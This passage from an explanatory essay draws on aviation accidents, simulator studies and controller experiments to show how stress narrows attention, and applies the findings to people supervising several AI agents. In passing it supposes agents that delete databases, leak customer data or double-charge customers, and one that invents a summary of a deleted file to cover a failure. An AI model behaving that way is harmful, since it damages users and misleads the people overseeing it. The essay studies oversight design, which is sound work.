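The BEA argues most directly for narrowed attention when it discusses the monitoring pilot's failure to respond to the long warning, but it presents narrowing only as a possibility. In the previous 46 seconds, he had read out messages in a disorganised way, switched on the wing de-icing, watched his colleague's flying, changed the source of the speed data and started calling the captain. These shifts of attention resemble the haphazard searching that Staal describes under extreme load more than they resemble fixation.

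The pilot flying may well have noticed the warning. He set the engines to full thrust when it began and soon asked whether he had done so. Full thrust would make sense as part of the response to an approaching stall near the ground. If he did notice the warning, he drew the wrong conclusion from it, or in Landman's terms, had the wrong frame. A louder warning might help someone whose attention is elsewhere, but not someone who has heard the warning and thinks it is false or believes the aircraft is flying too fast.

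### What training and displays explain

The copilots had practised stalls only in basic training and in one or two simulator sessions at low altitude, where they expected the warning and had prepared their response. A few months before the accident, they had done a simulator exercise with unreliable speed readings, but it had none of the error messages that filled their display over the Atlantic. The BEA thinks this difference may explain why they didn't connect the failure with the procedure they had practised.

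The displays made the situation harder to understand. The computers had detected that the speed measurements disagreed, but the crew saw only the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. One message gave a maximum speed without a minimum, which could suggest that flying too fast was the main danger. The green crossbars that guide the pilot's steering disappeared and then came back, which made them look trustworthy. By the time of the long stall warning, the crossbars were guiding the pilot to climb at 1,400 feet a minute.

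The stall warning also became misleading. It stopped when the measured speed fell so low that the computers treated their measurement of the wings' angle as invalid. Lowering the nose, which was the correct response, made the measurement valid again and restarted the warning. At least twice, the pilot flying apparently responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. An AI dashboard would have a similar flaw if it counted only the errors agents reported, because an agent that had crashed completely would appear to have none.

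The behaviour of other crews is the best evidence that narrowing was not the main problem. The BEA studied earlier incidents in which aircraft lost their speed readings at cruising height. Nearly all the crews who heard a stall warning considered it surprising and irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable speed. Those crews may have been stressed too, but their aircraft stayed close to their flight paths and they came to no harm. The crew of flight 447 differed from them in pulling the nose up and holding it there, not in ignoring the warning.

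The BEA attributes the size of that first pull to startle and emotional shock, made worse by a lack of practice in flying by hand at high altitude. Stress may therefore have done the most harm by causing an abrupt movement of the controls rather than by narrowing attention. The BEA found it much harder to explain why the pilot kept the nose up.

In another of the NASA review's 12 accidents, the crew made the opposite mistake and acted at once on a false warning. A faulty stall warning went off during take-off, and the first officer, thinking the aircraft would not fly, unexpectedly handed control to the captain. The captain put the aircraft back down without enough runway left. Supervisors of AI face the same problem when an agent reports an error, because they have to both notice the report and judge whether it is true.

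### An indicator light over the Everglades

On 29 December 1972, the crew of Eastern Air Lines flight 401 were approaching Miami when the light that confirms the nose wheel is locked in position did not come on. They abandoned the landing, climbed to 2,000 feet and flew west while they looked into the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Eastern Air Lines, Inc. L-1011, N310EA, Miami, Florida, December 29, 1972* (1973) records that the aircraft crashed with 176 people on board, killing 99. Two more died later.

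The NTSB wrote that the three pilots and a fourth person in the cockpit "became engrossed in the malfunction". Someone had disconnected the autopilot by accident and nobody noticed, according to the FAA's summary, *Lockheed Model L-1011*. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-73-11 thru 13* places the crash about six minutes after the crew abandoned the landing. Nobody monitored the flight instruments during the last four minutes, according to the official finding quoted in This Day in Aviation's *29 December 1972*.

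The crew's attention narrowed, with fatal results, but there is little sign of acute stress. The finding refers to preoccupation and distraction, not fear or confusion. Nobody measured how the crew felt, and a nose wheel that may not be locked is a reason for concern, so they may have been mildly stressed. But they had given themselves time to work on the light, and they had not noticed the descent, so it could not have made them feel threatened.

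According to the FAA's summary, a poor division of duties also contributed. With everyone working on the light, nobody had the job of watching the aircraft's altitude. A team that supervises AI agents can make the same mistake even when calm, if an interesting failure draws everyone into one conversation and nobody watches the other agents.

Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, describe an industry analysis of 18 accidents and incidents in which pilots lost awareness of what the aircraft was doing. In every case, the crew's attention had first moved away from the flight path, sometimes because pilots deliberately turned to another task, such as paperwork, and sometimes because of a human limitation such as disorientation.

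The layout of a control room's screens can also affect what people miss. In *Advancing maritime technology* (2024), 16 marine engineers monitored a simulated ship's engine room on two versions of a display. One showed all the readings, and the other showed only the most important ones and put the rest in pop-up boxes. Every fault affected at least one reading that was visible on both. With the pop-up version, the engineers were slower to notice two of the four types of fault and missed them more often. The paper warns that the boxes may cause attentional tunnelling, another term for narrowing. But nobody recorded where the engineers looked, and they may have been slower simply because opening and reading the boxes took time. The study also didn't measure stress, so it provides no evidence that stress contributed.

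### Controllers who thought the stress was over

Borghini, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020), in *A multimodal and signals fusion approach*, tested whether air traffic controllers know when they are stressed. Sixteen young men who had just finished controller training each managed simulated traffic over Istanbul for an hour. The first and last 15 minutes had no deliberately stressful events. The second 15 minutes included three moderately stressful events of 20 seconds each, such as a technician standing next to the controller with a loudly ringing phone. The third 15 minutes included three more stressful events, such as the radar picture disappearing.

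Every five minutes, the controllers rated their own stress from 1 to 5, and experts sitting behind them rated the controllers' stress and how well they were managing the traffic. Both sets of stress ratings rose during the two stressful periods and fell in the last period. But the performance ratings dropped when the stressful events began and did not recover. An index that combined brain activity, sweating and variations in heartbeat also stayed as high in the last period as in the worst one.

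Borghini and colleagues conclude that controllers and experts alike underestimated the stress, but this applies only to the last 15 minutes, since their ratings rose as expected during the events. The conclusion also depends on whether the index measured stress. The researchers built the index by training a program to distinguish the first period from the third. Because everyone went through the periods in the same order, fatigue or anything else that built up over the hour would also have helped the program distinguish them. It could then have classified the last period as stressful simply because it came late. Taken separately, neither the sweating measure nor the heartbeat measure changed significantly across the four periods.

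The evidence for a lasting drop in performance does not depend on the index, though fatigue could also explain the drop. Whatever the cause, the controllers managed traffic less well than at the start while rating their stress as low. A developer who has just recovered a deleted database might likewise say they feel fine and go back to watching three AI agents before they can do it well.

The experiment did not record where the controllers looked, so it can't show whether their attention narrowed. It also didn't include experienced controllers, who might have judged their own state better or found the events less disturbing.

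### Looking without understanding

Recording gaze would not be enough to show what people attend to or understand. Mumaw and Billman explain that people can look at an instrument while thinking about their holiday or listening to the radio, and can notice movement at the edge of their vision without looking at it. Even someone who looks at a display and thinks about it may not understand what it implies.

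In an experiment published in 2007, Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens put a simulated Boeing 747 into a mode in which it would not begin its planned descent. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure in time that the aircraft was in the right mode. Of the other 16, nine looked at the label showing the wrong mode but did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend were surprised and could not explain why.

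Those nine pilots looked at the information but either didn't register it or didn't know what it meant, so the problem was not spatial narrowing or a failure to look. The same seems to be true of the people in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment who misread the evidence of a hidden defect in an AI's code. They would have appeared attentive in a study that measured only where they looked.

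## What reduces narrowing or limits its harm

What helps depends on the cause of the problem. A brighter label, for example, would probably not have helped the pilots who looked straight at the wrong mode and did nothing. A supervisor with too many outputs to check needs different help from one who has just had a shock or one who now watches only one agent. It makes sense to prevent the stress first, because many of the measures that do so also help people who would have missed things while calm.

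### Less to review, and more time for it

Giving one person less to check lowers time pressure. In a study by Szalma and Teo, students detected more signals and felt less distressed when they monitored one display than when they monitored eight.

Checking everything an AI produces can also be demoralising. In workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, just under 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to use their judgement, for example by concentrating on borderline marks. The workshops collected opinions, so they can't show which approach catches more errors.

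*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) proposes pausing agents at checkpoints designers set in advance, and whenever the program coordinating the agents detects something unusual, such as rising costs. Routine work would go ahead without approval, since frequent or hurried approval requests make reviews worse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the point at which agents outpace their reviewers "oversight saturation", and warns that it can arrive unnoticed long before anything fails.

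The choice of AI system also affects how much people have to review, and comparing only the systems' accuracy can miss this difference. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, one needed human review of 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 1,000 tasks, that is 96 extra reviews, or 24 minutes of work for someone who checks four a minute.

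Reviewing less is safe only if the unreviewed work rarely contains serious errors. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that an agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related changes in context. Grouping changes reduces interruptions, but if the unit is too large, a developer who finds one odd change in an hour's work will again doubt the rest.

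### Early notice and a way back

Early notice gives people time to prepare, but it may need to be specific. In Kinney and O'Hare's simulator, none of the pilots crashed when they expected the engine failure, but they knew what was going to fail. In the experiment by Helton and colleagues, a sudden change in workload was upsetting with or without a warning. A message that an agent "may behave unexpectedly" is therefore unlikely to help much, though a message that it has started editing the billing code might.

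Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing an agent's honesty before relying on its reports, for example by asking it to summarise a deliberately deleted file. If the agent produces a summary anyway, the developer knows not to trust its account of a real failure. They also suggest comparing an agent's summaries with the log of its actions. Both are proposals, and neither would catch every odd action. A system that warns earlier has to act on weaker evidence, so more of its warnings will be false.

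According to the appraisal model, making actions reversible should also reduce stress, but the simulator experiments on surprise did not vary how easily pilots could undo the damage. But restoring a system can leave some consequences in place, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes such cases among its categories of failure. Restoring the old billing code doesn't refund the customers the agent has already charged twice. An untested backup may keep the developer calm at first, but not if it fails when they try to use it.

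### Practising under stress

Some surprises will happen anyway, and training can prepare people for them. According to Saunders, Driskell and colleagues (1996), in *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance*, the approach began in the early 1970s as a treatment for phobias. It has three phases:

1. People learn what stress is and how it affects them.
2. They learn and rehearse ways of coping, such as relaxing or solving the problem step by step.
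3. They use these skills in conditions that become more and more like the real situation.

Stress exposure training combines coping skills with practice at the job itself. Trainers usually wait until people know the task and then raise the stress gradually, because too much stress too soon can interfere with learning.

Saunders and colleagues pooled the controlled studies of stress inoculation training and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress. The trainer's experience, the setting and the trainees' initial anxiety did not significantly limit the benefit. In a separate review of 37 studies of three-phase training, 67% of the studies found a significant improvement on a stressful task.

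Nobody can rehearse every emergency, so it matters whether the benefits of stress training carry over to new situations. Driskell, Johnston and Salas (2001), in *Does stress training generalize to novel settings?*, measured performance and self-reported stress before training, after training for a particular task and stressor, and again with a new stressor or task. The benefits persisted under the new conditions. This result is encouraging for people who supervise AI, but it comes from a laboratory study.

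McClernon, McCauley and colleagues (2011), in *Stress Training Improves Performance During a Stressful Flight*, tested stress training in a real aircraft. Thirty people who had never flown learned to make turns and hold a course in a simulator. Half then spent five minutes with a foot in cold water while an experimenter advised them to breathe normally, focus on the task, ignore distractions and pay close attention to the flight figures they had to maintain. They practised for another ten minutes with the foot in the water. The others spent the same time in the simulator without the cold water or the advice.

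After a short break, everyone flew a light aircraft for 15 minutes with an instructor beside them. The stress-trained group flew more smoothly, and instructors who did not know which training each person had received rated them higher. The training accounted for about a fifth of the differences between people on each measure. But the two groups reported similar stress. In an earlier experiment by McClernon, which used cold water in both the training and the test, the training had reduced reported stress. Training with a stressor different from the one in the test seems to have helped people fly while stressed without making them feel calmer.

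The advice alone may have produced some of this benefit, since it told people to watch the figures that determined how well they did. McClernon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate its effect from that of the cold water. They also tested people straight after training, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasted.

The advice to concentrate on one display and ignore everything else was right for the trainees, because they wore blinders that hid everything but that display. If a developer supervising three running agents followed the same advice, they would be practising attentional narrowing. Training for that job should instead have people look at the other agents regularly while they deal with the one that has failed.

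### Practising without a script

Training can also make surprises easier to understand. Landman and colleagues (2018) had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft that most of them did not usually fly. Each pilot did 14 practice runs. Ten pilots knew in advance what would fail and repeated similar failures in blocks. The first time they met each block, the other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The type of failure, its timing and the wind also kept changing for them.

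Pilots whose training was unpredictable took longer to identify failures during practice than the other group. Both groups then took a surprise test that combined problems they had practised with one they had not. An engine slowly lost power during take-off, the rudder later lost most of its effect, and the pilots had to work out how to land. The pilots with unpredictable training understood the problems better and performed better, so their slow progress during practice was a poor guide to how well they would cope.

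The training did not make the pilots better at handling surprises in general. In another test, the speed indicator gradually became wrong, a fault unrelated to their training, and the groups did not differ significantly in surprise or performance. The benefit in the main test probably came from a better understanding of how the aircraft behaved with uneven thrust. That test had only ten pilots in each group, and the experimenters moved three pilots between groups to balance their experience.

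According to other research summarised by LaFollette, Frank and colleagues (2026), varied, unpredictable training prepares people for new situations better than repetitive practice does. A team could therefore vary which agent fails in its drills, how the fault appears and whether the usual stop command works. But practising with an agent that deletes databases might not prepare people for one that leaks customer data, unless the drills also teach a skill that is useful in both cases, such as how to cut off an agent's access.

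Tools meant to calm people during an emergency have done less well. The FOCUS cockpit assistant, which Duchevet and colleagues tested with five pilots, brightened and dimmed the cockpit lights to guide slow breathing. One pilot said the light was a reminder to breathe deeply, but others found it hard to follow while dealing with the failed automation. A wristband also vibrated 60 times a minute to imitate a calm heartbeat, but none of the pilots noticed it. They might have benefited anyway, but the experiment was too small to show this. A developer who can pause their AI agents has a better chance of using such techniques.

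### Checklists and a second person

A checklist reduces the load on working memory because the person doesn't have to remember the next step or how many remain. If stress leaves them able to hold only one or two things in mind, each line should contain one action and a way to tell that it has worked, and should not require them to remember a number from an earlier line. A checklist for AI incidents could also include a step to check every other running agent, which would interrupt fixation on the one that failed.

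These features are inferred from how stress affects memory, and there is little direct evidence for them. Dismukes and colleagues list checklist design both as a way to reduce pilots' errors and as a subject that needs more research. In the accidents they analysed, some crews left a checklist unfinished or never called for it. A checklist also doesn't help people who can't diagnose the problem if they need the correct diagnosis to find it, as the Air France 447 crew would have. The first lines should therefore work for any fault. A developer's checklist might start with pausing all the agents and calling a colleague.

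A colleague can look where the developer isn't looking. Duchevet and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which crews that handled unexpected events well had better teamwork than crews that handled them badly. This doesn't prove teamwork was the cause, because skilled crews may be better at both.

A second person adds little if both people look at the same thing. Four people were in the cockpit over the Everglades, and nobody watched the altitude. It is safer to assign one person to the failed agent and another to the rest, each with their own screen. The second person also needs the authority to act. On flight 447, the monitoring copilot told his colleague several times to descend, but the aircraft kept climbing.

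### Alerts, and why louder ones can fail

An alert has to draw attention away from whatever holds it. In the robot experiment by Dehais and colleagues, briefly removing the display that people were fixated on worked well, though it was combined with an explanation. The FOCUS system left the display in place and drew a box around any instrument that the pilot had neglected for too long. The box disappeared once an eye tracker detected that the pilot had looked at the instrument. One pilot who had missed a change in speed was glad of the reminder.

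The same boxes also caused trouble. When pilots neglected several instruments, red boxes accumulated, and the pilots were unsure which to look at first. The eye tracker sometimes missed a glance, so boxes stayed on instruments the pilot was already looking at. A dashboard for AI agents could avoid some of this by highlighting only the most urgent neglected agent.

Alerts can also use touch, which does not compete with a crowded screen, but the evidence is weak. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) tested vibration cues for people monitoring ground and aerial vehicles. It relied on participants' ratings of their own awareness after each trial, and it had too few participants to test reliably whether the best type of cue depended on the vehicle.

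Making an alarm louder to reach someone who has missed it can make things worse. A sudden loud sound can startle people, who may then think less clearly for up to a minute. Continuous noise made Hockey's participants attend even more to what they already considered most important, which might be the wrong thing. A louder alarm also does not help someone who has heard it and believes it is false.

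Such disbelief is often reasonable. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false. On those figures, about 760 alerts a day are real. A team that dealt with a random third of the alerts would reach about 250 of the real ones and miss about 510. Making the alerts twice as loud would not change these numbers, but removing false alerts would let the team reach more of the real ones.

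Alarms that sound together can also make each other harder to notice. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, many alarms and a badly designed interface hindered the operators' attempts to regain control, according to *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction* (Hinss, Brock and Roy, 2022). If a shared database fails and all of a developer's agents send urgent messages, the developer has to work out that there is only one problem.

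### Adapting to the operator

An adaptive system estimates the operator's state and changes the work to suit it, perhaps by taking over a task or simplifying the screen, while an adaptable system lets the operator choose whether to make such changes. Hinss and colleagues prefer adaptive systems because people may not judge their own state accurately. For example, the air traffic controllers who rated their stress as low but managed traffic less well than before would have had little reason to ask for help.

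It is hard to measure the operator's state accurately and soon enough. *Human Supervisor Workload Prediction* (2025) used a chest strap, motion trackers, an eye tracker, two armbands and a microphone, among other devices, to estimate the workload of people supervising a simulated drone. Few developers would wear that much equipment to review code. *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems* (2025) describes an experiment that held each level of workload for five minutes to give the body's signals time to respond, but an emergency may be over by then.

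Even an accurate system for detecting overload can raise many false alarms, because overload is rare. Conklin and colleagues cite laboratory estimates of workload that were more than 90% accurate. Suppose a supervisor is overloaded for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, and the system classifies 90% of overloaded minutes and 90% of normal minutes correctly. It will detect about 22 of the 24 overloaded minutes but also flag about 46 of the 456 normal ones. About two-thirds of its interventions will therefore come when the supervisor doesn't need help.

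Some of these errors could do harm. A developer absorbed in a difficult diagnosis may have a raised heart rate and wide pupils without feeling threatened. If the system classifies this as stress and hides the other agents, it causes the narrowing it was meant to prevent. When the automation takes over a task at the busiest moment, it can also leave the supervisor unaware of what it did, which they may need to know a minute later.

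Monitoring operators can itself cause stress. Grzeszczuk, Pochwatko and colleagues (2025), in *Building Trustworthy Cognitive Monitoring for Safety-Critical Human Tasks*, acknowledge that operators may fear that employers will use the data to judge and dismiss them. They propose developing the technology gradually, first with volunteers playing computer games, then in simulators, and finally in real workplaces. Openness may reassure people, but being judged by others is one of the most reliable ways to raise cortisol in the laboratory, so an employer would also need to strictly limit who sees the data.

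### Routing reviews by load

Conklin and colleagues propose estimating an operator's load from the operator's surroundings instead of their body. Their example is a submarine technician who operates the combat system and watches a cybersecurity display for a network of nearly a thousand devices. An AI investigates alerts and writes out its reasoning, which the technician is supposed to review.

The submarine already records much of what makes the technician busy. The proposed rules rate load as high if, for example, the crew is tracking more than 15 nearby vessels or other contacts, the submarine is at periscope depth, or it has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. The system combines this with the estimated risk of each alert and chooses one of four actions:

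- let the AI handle the alert and keep a record
- ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning
- ask the technician to check all of it
- send it to experts on shore, if the submarine can communicate

The system shows the technician fewer low-value alerts as the technician's workload rises, and more alerts as a separate estimate of exposure to attack rises. During routine communications, the technician has time to spare and the network is open to attack, so the system shows more alerts. When the submarine is evading a torpedo and has no outside connection, the system shows fewer.

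Conklin and colleagues present a design argument rather than a trial. Their central claim is that the surroundings predict how well people review, which they call "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result", and they acknowledge that their thresholds need calibrating. The rules also measure task load rather than stress, and the same 15 contacts might be routine for one technician and alarming for another.

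The plan is riskiest when load and exposure are both high, which is when Conklin and colleagues expect an intrusion to do the most damage. The technician most needs to understand the attack then, but has the least time to do so. An attacker might also try to make the technician look busy so that the system hides alerts. Partly for this reason, Conklin and colleagues exclude some signals from the capacity estimate, though they still include the volume of alerts. They also want the system to keep every hidden alert for later audit and to make the technician review a sample regularly. Those reviews should help the technician stay in practice, but an audit after the watch is too late to stop an attack.

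A similar system for developers could use the number of running agents or whether a release is in progress. It would need testing against a simpler rule that ranks alerts by risk alone, because it might work no better.

### Proposals for overseeing AI

Recent proposals for overseeing AI are more concerned with fatigue, boredom and excessive trust than with acute stress. None of these reports a test on people under acute stress:

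| Proposal | What it would change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Native Applications* | When agents pause for review | A design that cites earlier research on approvals |
| Faas and colleagues | Twelve aspects of the interface, including how demanding and meaningful the work is | Workshops in which people checked an AI's marking |
| Mitchell and colleagues | Interfaces, breaks, rotation and checks on reviewers | A position paper drawing on earlier research |
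| Grzeszczuk and colleagues | Monitoring of operators' mental state | A plan for development |
| Conklin and colleagues | Which alerts reach a busy operator | A design and an untested hypothesis |

The dashboard by Long and colleagues was tested with developers supervising several agents, but the trial did not put them under stress either. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. The evidence for stress training is much stronger, but it comes from other kinds of work.

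Some of the measures that Mitchell and colleagues list could backfire in an emergency. For example, they suggest asking reviewers questions before important approvals, such as what evidence would change their mind. This may help a calm reviewer think more carefully. But a 20-second question asked about each of 12 outputs adds four minutes to the review, and answering it well requires working memory, which stress reduces. Such questions would suit actions that can wait. Reviewers should be able to trigger an emergency stop without justifying it.

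Other measures on the list don't depend on the reviewer's judgement at the time. An organisation can schedule breaks, rotate people between jobs and have a second person check consequential actions. It can also plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers a break if they miss them. Mitchell and colleagues argue that measures like these keep working as a reviewer's judgement gets worse, which should make them useful under stress as well as fatigue. However, planted errors don't help during a real incident, because they add to the reviewer's load and could draw attention away from the actual fault.
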